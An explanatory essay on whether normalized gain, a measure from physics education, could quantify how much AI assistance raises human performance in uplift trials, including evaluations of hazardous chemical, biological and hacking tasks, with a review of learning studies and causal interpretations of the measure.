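# Normalized gain as a measure of how much AI raises human performance

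## What normalized gain is and why it might be used for AI

Normalized gain (g) is a measure of improvement between two tests. It is the rise from the first test (the pre-test) to the second (the post-test), divided by the largest rise that was possible:

g = (post-test − pre-test) / (maximum score − pre-test)

Normalized gain (g) is a measure from education research, commonly described as "the amount students learned divided by the amount they could have ..." (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016). A class that averages 40% before a course and 70% after it has risen 30 points out of a possible 60, so its g is 0.5. A g of 0 means that scores did not change, 1 means that they reached the maximum, and a negative g means that they fell. *Normalized gain*, the 2016 guide for physics instructors quoted above, calls it the standard way to report results on tests of physics concepts.

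Researchers who test AI systems have a similar measurement problem. They give people an AI assistant and a hard, sometimes hazardous, technical task, and want to know how much better those people do than they would without the assistant. Normalized gain looks like a natural way to measure this, although nobody seems to have tried it on hazardous tasks.

### Uplift, and who needs a number for it

The field calls this improvement uplift, meaning the change in what people can do that access to an AI system causes, compared with what they could do without it. The comparison group usually still has some help. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), describes the common design, in which one group gets AI tools and a control group works without them but keeps basic internet access. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro,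 Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives a user beyond what search engines, open documents and ordinary software provide.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several competing senses of "uplift". The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute ties the word to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI seldom uses it, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a label because it implies that people improve, but uplift in the sense used above can also be zero or negative.

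Developers need a numerical measure of uplift because they have made promises that depend on one. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" toward biological threats, and Anthropic whether its models "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (both quoted by Vaccaro and colleagues). Neither phrase specifies an amount. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defines uplift as material when the AI raises a score by a statistically significant amount that is also at least 10% of the scale's range. The increase must appear both between groups and within one group that works first without the AI and then with it.

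The size requirement is in raw points, so on a 100-point scale, a rise from 5 to 15 meets it as well as a rise from 85 to 95 does. The normalized gain is 0.11 for the first rise and 0.67 for the second. A developer that switched to normalized gain could therefore reach a different decision about the same model from the same data.

Someone outside the companies, such as a government, may have to set the threshold for uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to require a review whenever uplift passes a preset value, and want national AI safety institutes to pool results across developers. Pooling requires comparable figures, which mostly do not exist yet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tabulates uplift estimates across model generations, but its column for uplift trials has entries such as "modest". Researchers have the same trouble when they try to combine studies, because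 each study uses its own task, outcome and analysis.

Some researchers doubt that a single number is the right goal. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that uplift is too poorly defined to measure easily. They would rather record success at many points along a laboratory procedure and describe how people used the AI. Their objection applies to any summary figure, including g.

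### A survey of 62 physics courses

Richard Hake, a physicist at Indiana University, popularized normalized gain in 1998. He wanted to know whether a newer style of teaching worked better than lectures, but the students in the courses he could compare started with very different levels of knowledge. Some classes averaged 18% on the pre-test, about what guessing yields on a test with five options per question, while others averaged as much as 71%.

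*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) compares results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students in high schools, colleges and universities. The students took the Force Concept Inventory or its forerunner, which are multiple-choice tests of understanding of the basic ideas of Newtonian mechanics. Fourteen courses were traditional, with passive lectures, recipe-style laboratory work and exams on routine problems. The other 48 made substantial use of "interactive engagement," in which students do activities and get immediate feedback from classmates and instructors. The average g was 0.23 for the traditional courses and 0.48 for the interactive ones, with standard deviations between courses of 0.04 and 0.14.

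He also defined three bands that physics teachers still use: low (below 0.3), medium (from 0.3 up to 0.7) and high (0.7 and above). Every traditional course was low. Of the interactive courses, seven were low, 41 were medium and none was high; the best reached 0.69. The bands are convenient for sorting courses, but the cut-offs aren't based on any outside standard of competence, so a g of 0.3 on a mechanics test doesn't correspond to any particular ability a student has gained.

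Hake's main argument for g was that it barely correlated with pre-test scores. A fair comparison of teaching should not depend on how much the students already knew, but the two obvious alternatives to g did. Average post-test scores correlated with average pre-test scores at +0.55, because classes that start ahead tend to finish ahead. Raw gains correlated with pre-test scores at −0.49, because classes that start ahead have less room to rise. For g the correlation was +0.02. In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, Hake (2001) called this an experimental justification for using g to compare courses, and illustrated the measure with two points from his graph. One class started at 44% and rose 19 points out of a possible 56, for a g of 0.34. Another started at 32% and rose 47 out of 68, for a g of 0.69.

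The near-zero correlation between g and pre-test score is an experimental result that the algebra doesn't guarantee. Becker pointed out in 2001 that if the post-test score stays fixed, g must fall as the pre-test score rises. Hake accepted the mathematics but replied that post-test scores don't stay fixed, since better-prepared classes also finish higher. His reply is reasonable, but it relies on the pattern of scores in those 62 courses, which other people on other tasks might not show. Even for physics classes, McKagan and colleagues report that later studies disagree about whether the correlation is near zero.

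Hake called g a "rough measure" of a course's effectiveness. From 1992 he had asked for data at talks, at meetings and on email lists, and he warned that this would favour outstanding courses, because instructors with small gains seldom publish them. He argued that such a sample could still show whether interactive teaching *can* do much better than lectures, which was what he wanted to know. Nobody had assigned students to courses at random. McKagan and colleagues say that only about half of the gains came from matched data, meaning scores from students who took both tests, while Hake says that a majority of the courses used it. In unmatched data, if weak students drop out before the post-test, their departure alone raises g.

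Two of the survey's limits are directly relevant to AI. Each of the 62 points is a class average, so the correlation of +0.02 does not show how g behaves for one person. Also, no class averaged below 18% or above 71% on the pre-test, whereas novices attempting a difficult laboratory task often start very near zero.

The fraction predates Hake. *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations* (Bao, 2006) traces it to Frank Gery, who proposed an identical "gap-closing measure" for studies of teaching methods in a 1972 volume on economics education. The psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues had used it in 1949 under the name "effectiveness index," which Hake learned only after his survey. Bao also distinguishes two calculations that are both called normalized gain. Group gain, which Hake used, is calculated from the group's average scores. Mean individual gain is the average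 of each person's g, and it can differ from group gain.

Education researchers still report g, usually alongside other analyses. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) used it to measure what students learned from AI "peers" in physics, and considered it alongside a close reading of the students' conversations. *Post-Lecture Interactive Environments for Conceptual Learning* (2026), a classroom experiment with mixed reality, reports g as a supplementary descriptive statistic, while its main analysis adjusts post-test scores for the baseline. *StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI tutors with human ones, reports raw gains with a statistical adjustment for the pre-test. Confusingly, it calls these gains g, although they are not divided by the maximum possible gain.

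### The appeal for AI studies

Normalized gain is tempting for uplift studies because both the participants and the tests vary. Participants start at different levels, as Hake's classes did. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), for example, describes a hacking trial by Meta that included both inexperienced and highly skilled participants. The tests vary even more. One study counts finished laboratory tasks, another counts correct answers, and a third has experts mark written plans on an 11-point scale or estimate a plan's chance of success.

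Normalized gain has no units and its top value is always 1, so it seems to put results from different groups and tests on one scale. Suppose an assistant takes beginners from 20% to 60% and practitioners from 60% to 80%. The beginners gained twice as many points, but both groups closed half of the gap to a perfect score, so both have a g of 0.5. If a coding trial and a biology trial each produced a g of 0.5, a regulator might understandably read them as equal amounts of help.

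No published trial of AI on hazardous tasks appears to report normalized gain. Gupta and colleagues list the statistical methods of eleven studies with human participants, including their own. The methods range from descriptive statistics and t-tests to regression models, and none is normalized gain. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations, and those that give a figure for the effect use an uplift ratio, meaning performance with AI divided by performance without it. Neither table is complete, so a company's documents may contain an exception.

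The individual trials fit the pattern. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with or without AI. It reports that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within what chance could produce. It also reports risk ratios for finishing the sequence and odds ratios for getting further through its steps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its result as a ratio, reporting that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet.

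Two trials came close to Hake's design because the same people worked first without the AI and then with it. Meta's hacking trial did this with 62 volunteers. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon did it with 43 to 45 participants in each of four weapons domains, who wrote a plan on the first day and revised it with the AI on the second. Both teams could have calculated a normalized gain from their scores, but the Amazon team instead reported differences in expert ratings and tested them for significance.

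### Four conditions

The people who run these trials may leave out g simply from habit, since few of them come from physics education. Whether g would be a good estimate of uplift depends on four things all being true.

The maximum score used to calculate normalized gain has to be one that people can attain. Anyone who understands elementary mechanics can get a perfect score on the Force Concept Inventory. But the attainable maximum may be well below 100% on a task that trained people often fail, or on a scale where experts never give full marks. If an AI raises people's scores from 40% to 60%, g is 0.33 against a maximum of 100%, but 0.67 if nobody could in practice have scored above 70% and that is used as the maximum.

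Dividing by the possible improvement also makes sense only if the AI fixes roughly the same share of what each person would have got wrong, so that someone at 40% goes to 70% and someone at 80% goes to 90%. But people might simply copy the AI's answers, in which case everyone may end up at 70% wherever they began. Then g is 0.5 for a person who started at 40% and 0.25 for one who started at 60%, so it depends on the user's starting score as well as on the AI.

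Normalized gain needs scores with little measurement error. The pre-test score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so an error in it distorts both the measured improvement and the maximum possible improvement. Suppose someone whose true ability is 80% gets lucky and scores 90% on the pre-test, then scores 90% with the AI. The true g is 0.5, but the measured g is 0. Such errors largely cancel out in a big class, and Hake estimated the random error in g at about 0.04 for the 33 courses where he could calculate it. They cancel less reliably in small groups, and some uplift trials have had eight to ten people in each condition.

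Finally, g measures the AI's effect only if nothing else caused the gain. Between a pre-test and a post-test, people practise, rest, look things up and get used to the task, and g does not separate these effects from the AI's. In the Amazon trial, the participants who came back to revise their plans had the AI on the second day, but they also had up to four more hours. The participants who never received the AI did not come back, so Gupta and colleagues could not measure how much a plan improves with a second day and only a search engine.

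## What the post-test measures: working with AI or learning from it

Hake's students took both tests alone, so their gain between the two measured what they had learned. In trials of AI uplift, people usually still have the AI when researchers measure their performance, so the same formula for g measures how much better they do while using the AI rather than how much they learned from it.

In an assisted post-test, people can still use the AI, so g is the share of the possible improvement that they and the tool achieve together. In an unassisted post-test, they no longer have the AI, so g is the share they achieve by learning. The assisted gain corresponds more directly to uplift as defined here, which depends on what people can do with access to an AI. A high assisted gain doesn't show that people have become more skilled, though it's easy to read it that way. *Principles and Guidelines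 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test captures the ability it is supposed to capture.

### A design with three tests

A trial can measure both gains if people take an unassisted pre-test, then an assisted post-test, then an unassisted post-test. Suppose a trainee scores 40% alone, 85% with an AI assistant, and 34% alone after losing the assistant. The largest possible rise from the pre-test is 60 points in both calculations:

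assisted g = (85 − 40) / 60 = 0.75

unassisted g = (34 − 40) / 60 = −0.10

The trainee closes three quarters of the gap to a perfect score when working with the assistant (a normalized gain of 0.75), but scores slightly lower than before once it is taken away (−0.10). Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the trainee had nearly mastered the subject, and someone who saw only the second might conclude that the assistant was useless.

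The three tests need different questions, so that people can't reuse remembered answers, and must be equally hard. *StudentBench*, the comparison of AI and human tutors, handled this by randomizing which of two test forms came first. The trial also needs a control arm that takes all three tests without AI, to allow for practice and tiredness.

### Better with the AI, worse without it

The best-known trial to separate the two effects took place in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested two GPT-4 tutors with nearly a thousand students. One resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had prompts, written with help from teachers, that were meant to protect learning. In each session, students first solved practice problems with one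 of the tutors or with only their notes and textbook, then took an exam with no resources.

On the practice problems, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the safeguarded tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group. The safeguarded-tutor group scored about the same as the control group, so its improvement during practice produced no measurable benefit on the exam. Bastani and colleagues found that students often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them, and that these students did not think they had learned less. Asking people how much they have learned is therefore a poor substitute for testing them without AI.

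These percentages compare the groups with one another, so they are not normalized gains. A student who did 17% worse than the control group on the exam might still have known more than before the lesson. That student's unassisted g would then be positive but smaller than the control group's.

An online experiment with fractions comes closer to the three-test design. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave participants three easy problems to solve alone, then 11 problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, then three more alone. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. The AI group solved more of the 11 problems than the control group. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with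 77% for the control group. The difference among the 585 people analyzed was statistically significant but small.

The loss was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. Their solve rate fell by 11 percentage points from the pre-test to the final test, to 65%, while the control group's rose by one point. This gives a g of about −0.46 for those who asked for answers and 0.04 for the control group. The first figure is so large partly because the group started at about 76%, which left little room to improve, and the pre-test had only three problems. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Everyone got the same pay however many problems they solved, which gave them little reason to keep trying without the AI, and people with a strong motive might not give up so easily.

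Liu and colleagues had found a much bigger gap in an earlier version of the experiment, 57% against 74%, but that version had no pre-test. To screen out people who couldn't do basic fractions, they used scores on the first 12 problems, which the AI group had solved with the AI's help. Weak participants could therefore pass the screening with the AI but fail it without. A pre-test that everyone takes without AI removes this problem, whatever formula the researchers use afterwards.

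### Learning less is different from losing skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software developers learning Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. After a warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

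The assistant helped only a little with the tasks. All 26 people who had it finished both, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The difference in average speed was about two minutes and could have been due to chance. On the quiz, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67% in its summary, a gap of 17 points. The biggest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them alone.

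The trial had no pre-test on Trio, so we can't calculate normalized gain directly from its results. But if the developers would have scored zero on such a test, g is the quiz score as a fraction, or 0.50 with AI and 0.67 without. Both groups learned, but the AI group learned less. A report that the AI "reduced skill" by 17 points could easily make readers think the developers lost something they used to know.

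Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose how to use the assistant themselves, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The pilot studies also showed that a ban on AI is hard to enforce. On the first recruitment platform that Shen and Tamkin tried, 35% of the people in the no-AI condition used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Some used it on the quiz too. The researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, "unassisted" scores may reflect some help from AI, which would make the gap between the two gains look smaller than it is.

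### When the learning gain is positive

Other trials have found that people who used AI do as well as or better than those who didn't when both are later tested without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Half the sessions allowed AI. On a supervised test without AI immediately afterwards, students from those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

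Students had the same time limit in both conditions, and the researchers told them beforehand that they would have to demonstrate what they had learned. This may explain why only 9% of the students who used AI mainly had it do the work for them, while 61% mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations. In the fractions experiment, about 70% of those who used the AI had mainly asked for answers. The students who had the AI write for them submitted better essays on the first day, but they no longer had that advantage when they wrote alone a week later.

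A larger trial falls in between, since most of the gain from AI disappeared when participants worked without it but did not turn into a loss. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss. AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated ones by 0.83. When everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI, less educated participants who had used it scored only 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Among the more educated, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

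All of these trials were short, and the effect on learning could change with months of use. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. This resembles the Turkish result, in a much larger sample. However, the study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so other changes in their lives could account for part of the fall in exam scores.

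### AI tutors and Hake's g

Trials of AI tutors resemble Hake's survey more closely than most uplift trials do, because their purpose is to measure what students learn. One of them, *From Intuition to Understanding*, used a revised Force Concept Inventory as the pre-test and the original as the post-test. Between the tests, students talked with an AI "peer" based on GPT-4o. The treatment group discussed the questions they had got wrong, and the control group discussed the history of physics. After exclusions, 141 students remained.

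The treatment group's average score rose from 50.7% to 73.2%, and the control group's from 51.5% to 62.7%. *From Intuition to Understanding* reports normalized gains of 0.479 and 0.276. Applying Hake's formula to the group averages gives lower values, 0.46 and 0.23, possibly because the researchers averaged the gains of individual students. Either way, students who had only discussed history closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so the treatment group's g can't be attributed to the physics discussion alone.

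The AI was also bad at the test. It answered only 59% of the pre-test questions correctly when given written descriptions of the images, and 49% when given the images. A student who had copied its answers on an assisted test might have scored around 59%, for a g of about 0.17. The students who talked with it and then answered alone reached 73.2%. Learning from an AI can therefore produce a larger gain than relying on it, at least when the AI makes many mistakes and the student has some basis for noticing them. Today's models would do far better on such a test, so copying their answers would be much more effective.

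A Harvard trial led by Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller shows how much a reported gain can depend on the choice of starting score. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), 194 students in a physics course took one lesson from a custom AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning classroom. The lessons were in consecutive weeks, and the two groups took them in opposite orders. Tests before and after each lesson measured the students' mastery of the content. The trial compared the tutor with a well-taught class, so the result is the tutor's advantage over good teaching, not its whole effect.

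The published article, from 2025, reported that the median gain with the AI tutor was more than double the gain in class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), an independent re-analysis of the trial's public data, shows that the researchers calculated both gains by subtracting the same overall pre-test median, 2.75, from each group's median post-test score. Those scores were 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class, so the gains were 1.75 and 0.75, a ratio of 2.3. When the re-analysis instead subtracted each student's own pre-test score, the median gains were 1.58 and 1.21, and the tutor's advantage shrank to about 30%.

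Normalized gain would not have settled the matter, because the two groups share one starting score. Both gains are therefore divided by the same number, and their ratio stays at 2.3. The test also seems to have been too easy for some students. Shimabukuro (2025), in a summary written with AI help, says that the Harvard team used quantile regression, which can compare medians instead of averages, to avoid a ceiling effect. Their estimate of the tutor's effect was 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. Calculating g from average scores does not correct for a ceiling, so if the best students in the AI group could have scored higher on a harder test, g would understate what the group had learned.

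*StudentBench* dealt with the same problem by excluding anyone who scored above 24 out of 27 on the pre-test. Its students worked with a tutor for an hour and then, without help, answered new questions modelled on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Those with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than a control group that watched unrelated videos, a difference of fewer than two correct answers. This gain is modest compared with what the same models could add by answering the questions themselves.

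### Which gain matters for a hazardous task

For most threats, the assisted gain matters more. Someone who wants to cause harm needs the task done, but doesn't need to understand it or be able to repeat it alone. If that person keeps access to the AI, an unassisted post-test would underestimate the danger. A result like the one in Turkey, where students did 17% worse alone, would look reassuring even though the same students had done 48% better with the chatbot.

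Retained skill matters when a company can end access by closing a user's account or withdrawing a model. The unassisted gain indicates how much of the uplift would remain afterward. Ending access removes nearly all of the added risk if people keep almost none of the uplift, but if they keep most of it, the company has to act before they learn. This doesn't apply to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, because it runs on their own computer and the developer can't take it back. Meta's hacking trial and Amazon's trial of weapons planning both ended with the assisted stage, so they provide no estimate of what participants retained.

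An assisted score also depends on how well people can use the tool, which may improve with experience. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Participants typically had a single session with no practice trials, and only ten of the studies had conditions in which people were told whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence that people and AI worked better together in the studies with such feedback. A trial that gives novices one afternoon with a chatbot may therefore underestimate what they could do after months of use, even with the same model.

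### Knowledge and bench skill

Some work requires manual skill and judgement that text can't fully provide. A novice may be able to write down the right steps for a laboratory procedure but fail to carry them out, or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran a pilot trial with ten novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory, distinguish knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", meaning an improvement in practical ability in an actual laboratory. They argue that skill is often the main barrier for untrained people, and that much of it is tacit knowledge that usually takes years of practice to acquire.

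The distinction between practical and written tests is separate from the one between assisted and unassisted tests. A person at a laboratory bench can use the AI throughout but still has to do the work by hand, so an assisted practical test measures some of the person's own skill. On an assisted written test, the AI can produce the entire answer. The person may then do little more than copy it, and g mostly reflects how well the model writes answers.

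A written test can also miss bad advice. While preparing the Los Alamos trial, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. An expert marking a written plan might not notice that instruction, but a person using the machine would be stuck. Fluent writing may also raise a plan's marks without making the plan easier to carry out. A written test can also understate uplift, because it would not record the help an AI gives someone recovering from a practical mistake.

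In biology, AI helped novices greatly with computer-based problems but made no clear difference in the eight-week laboratory trial. These results are consistent with a gap between the two kinds of test, but the trials also used different tasks and participants, so the type of test is only one possible explanation.

Researchers can score hands-on skill directly. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomized trials in which 281 medical students with no surgical experience practised with an AI coach, with a human expert, or in a control group. The outcomes included ratings of the students' technical performance. In one trial the AI coach and the human tutor produced similar results, and in another the students with the AI coach performed better. The AI coaches were built for surgical training, so the trials are weak evidence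 about general chatbots, but they show that AI can teach manual skills as well as facts. Researchers could use such ratings, taken before and after training, to calculate a normalized gain for practical skill, which they could not do with a written test.

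## Why divide by the room left to improve

Dividing by the room left to improve is right only if people gain the same share of that room whatever their starting score. This applies whether they take the post-test with the AI or without it. If the share varies with the starting score, g can favour either novices or skilled people.

### The learning-rate model

Navarrete-Ulloa, Giaconi and Contador (2026), in *Normal gains*, express this assumption as an equation, which they call the learning-rate model:

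Y = X + (1 − X)F

Here X is a person's pre-test score and Y is the post-test score, both as fractions of the maximum. F is the fraction of the room left to improve that the person gains. The paper calls F a learning rate, although it is a share, not a speed. F can differ from person to person, but it must be independent of X, so it must not tend to rise or fall with the pre-test score.

For independent quantities, the average of a product equals the product of the averages. Averaging both sides of the equation therefore gives:

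mean Y = mean X + (1 − mean X) × mean F

Solving for the average of F gives:

mean F = (mean Y − mean X) / (1 − mean X)

The right-hand side is group gain. If the model is correct, group gain estimates the average share of their room to improve that people gained, and groups that started at different levels can be compared. Measurement error doesn't bias this estimate in large groups, though it distorts individual gains.

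The learning-rate model also explains why raw gains in Hake's survey fell as pre-test scores rose. Education researchers had noticed this pattern long before. *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used* (Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the psychologist Edward Thorndike attributed it to measurement error in 1924. Under the learning-rate model, the pattern would appear even if the tests had no measurement error, because people who start higher have less left to gain.

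But why should anyone gain a fixed share of what they don't know? Pritchard, Lee and Bao (2008), in *Mathematical learning models that depend on prior knowledge and instructional strategies*, offer an answer they call the pure memory model. A course covers a topic evenly, one piece of knowledge at a time. Students can learn only the pieces they don't already know, and each unknown piece has the same chance of sticking. The more a student knows, the more of the course is repetition. If t is the amount of teaching and α is the chance that a piece sticks, then:

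g = 1 − e^(−αt)

The starting score does not appear in this formula, so g is the same for everyone who takes the course.

People who use an AI during a test aren't learning piece by piece, so if they gain a fixed share of the room left to improve, it must be for a different reason. Suppose the AI answers 70% of questions correctly, its mistakes are independent of the user's, and the user always recognizes the right answer when either of them has it. Someone who would score 10% alone then misses a question only when both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the questions, and so scores 73%. Someone who would score 80% alone misses 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% and scores 94%. Both have a g of 0.7, which equals the AI's score.

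These conditions are demanding. Novices often can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. People and AI may also fail at the same hard questions. The AI might then solve none of the questions that someone scoring 80% gets wrong, and that person's g would be 0 even with perfect judgement.

Navarrete-Ulloa and colleagues caution that F is a joint property of the learner, the test and the population. It is therefore not a fixed property of an AI or its user, and an assistant with an average F of 0.7 on one biology test could have a very different average on another.

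### The share of failures that become successes

Many hazardous-task trials record only whether people complete a task. Let p0 be the proportion who succeed without the AI and p1 the proportion who succeed with it. The normalized gain is then:

g = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

In a randomized trial, p0 can come from the control arm, so this version doesn't need a pre-test.

Suppose 20% of people succeed alone and 60% succeed with the AI, so g is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Out of 100 people, 80 would fail alone. If the AI never causes anyone to fail, the 20 who would succeed alone also succeed with it, and the other 40 successes come from the 80. The AI therefore turns half of the failures into successes. Under this assumption, g has a causal meaning. It is the share of people who would succeed with the AI among those who would fail without it.

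Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this share the probability of sufficiency. They prove that the formula above gives its value under two conditions. The tool must not cause anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, and the comparison between people with and without it must be fair, for example because researchers assigned the tool at random. They also note that the same fraction appears in epidemiology as the "relative difference", which Mindel Sheps proposed in 1958, and in psychology as "causal power", a term from Patricia Cheng's 1997 theory of how people judge the strength of causes. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) derives it from a ratio of failure rates. In the example, the failure rate falls from 80% to 40%, so one minus the ratio is 1 − 40/80, which is again 0.5.

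Medicine uses this calculation for vaccines. In *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), Huitfeldt explains Sheps's reasoning with the polio vaccine, which can protect only people who would otherwise catch polio, so the natural number to divide by is the number of those people. The entomologist W. S. Abbott used an equivalent formula in 1925 to measure insecticides, because a spray can't kill an insect that would have died anyway.

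*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) uses Russian roulette as another example. One round kills a sixth of the people who would otherwise have survived. It therefore adds 15 percentage points to the risk of someone who already had a 10% chance of dying, but only 5 points for someone who had a 70% chance. The raw difference makes the game look safer for the second person. Dividing the added risk by the chance of surviving without the game gives one sixth for both, as it should, because the game is equally dangerous for both people.

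### When the tool makes some people fail

An AI can give bad advice or talk someone out of a correct answer, so the no-harm condition may not hold. In the example with 20% and 60%, at the opposite extreme, all 20 people who would succeed alone fail with the AI. All 60 successes then come from the 80 people who would have failed alone, so the share of failures the AI fixes is 60 / 80 = 0.75. A randomized trial would give the same results in both cases, because nobody does the task for the first time both with and without the AI. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the share could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75 without the no-harm condition. The measured g is the lowest of these values, so it can understate how many failures the AI fixes, and it doesn't show how many the AI causes.

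Teachers face the same problem. Miller, Lasry and colleagues (2010) note in *Losing it* that normalized gain assumes no right answers become wrong after instruction. Researchers can count such reversals when students answer the same questions before and after a course. In *On Guessing*, Smith and White (2021) adjust for lucky guesses to estimate how often students lose knowledge they really had. The estimate was nearly always below 0.05 in the economics classes they assessed. The assumption is therefore fairly safe for those classes, but this result is weak evidence about AI assistants, which can make confident mistakes that a lecturer wouldn't.

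If the AI does more harm than good overall, g is negative and is no longer a share of the room left to improve. Sheps argued that the loss from a harmful influence should instead be divided by the success rate without it, because the influence can harm only people who would otherwise succeed. In the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers had a g of about −0.46, but under Sheps's rule they lost only about 14% of what they could do before.

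### One obstacle among several

The causal reading can be correct for every group in a trial even if g differs between groups. According to Huitfeldt, the measure is stable when people who respond to a treatment are equally common at every level of baseline risk. For g to be stable, the AI tool must turn the same fraction of failures into successes among experts as among novices.

The uplift ratio can also be stable when g is not. This happens when some people can't succeed at all without the tool, but their success with it still depends on the task's other requirements. Suppose a laboratory task needs a sound plan and good bench work. Half of all people can make the plan alone, and the AI gives everyone a sound plan but doesn't help with the bench work. Among beginners, who get the bench work right 20% of the time, the AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%. Among trained technicians,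 who get it right 80% of the time, it raises the rate from 40% to 80%. The uplift ratio is 2 for both groups, but g is 0.11 for the beginners and 0.67 for the technicians.

Huitfeldt thinks this pattern is uncommon in medicine, and tentatively suggests that this is because our ancestors had no modern drugs, so natural selection would have acted on traits that made a drug necessary. Nothing similar applies to technical work, where a task often has several steps and an AI may help with only one of them. The success of Sheps's measure for vaccines therefore only weakly supports using g to measure AI uplift.

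### Why guessing cancels out

On multiple-choice tests, g has a real advantage over the raw difference and the uplift ratio. Suppose someone knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. On average, the person's score is:

score = k + (1 − k)c

If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with probability c of being right, the share of wrong answers is (1 − k)(1 − c). Guessing therefore shrinks both the room left to improve and the improvement between two tests by a factor of (1 − c), which cancels when we divide the improvement by the room left.

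For example, someone who knows 10% of the answers before a course and 55% after it, and guesses the rest, would on average score 28% and 64% on a test with five options per question. Knowledge rose by 45 points, but the score rose by 36. The ratio of after to before is 5.5 for knowledge and 2.3 for scores. The normalized gain is 0.5 for both.

Stewart and Stewart (2010), in *Correcting the Normalized Gain for Guessing*, tested this with 205 students at the University of Arkansas who took a test on electricity and magnetism before and after a course. For each question, students marked whether they were sure or guessing. A sure answer earned a full point if it was right and lost a quarter of a point if it was wrong, while a guess earned half a point with no penalty. This scoring gave students a reason to admit guessing.

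When the researchers counted every correct answer, the average score rose from 29.7% to 65.9%. When they gave no credit for guesses, it rose from 9.0% to 56.7%. Removing guesses increased the raw gain from 36 points to 48 and the ratio of post-test to pre-test scores from 2.2 to 6.3, but the normalized gain was 0.52 both times. An uplift ratio from a multiple-choice test can be much too low because people who know almost nothing still get some answers right.

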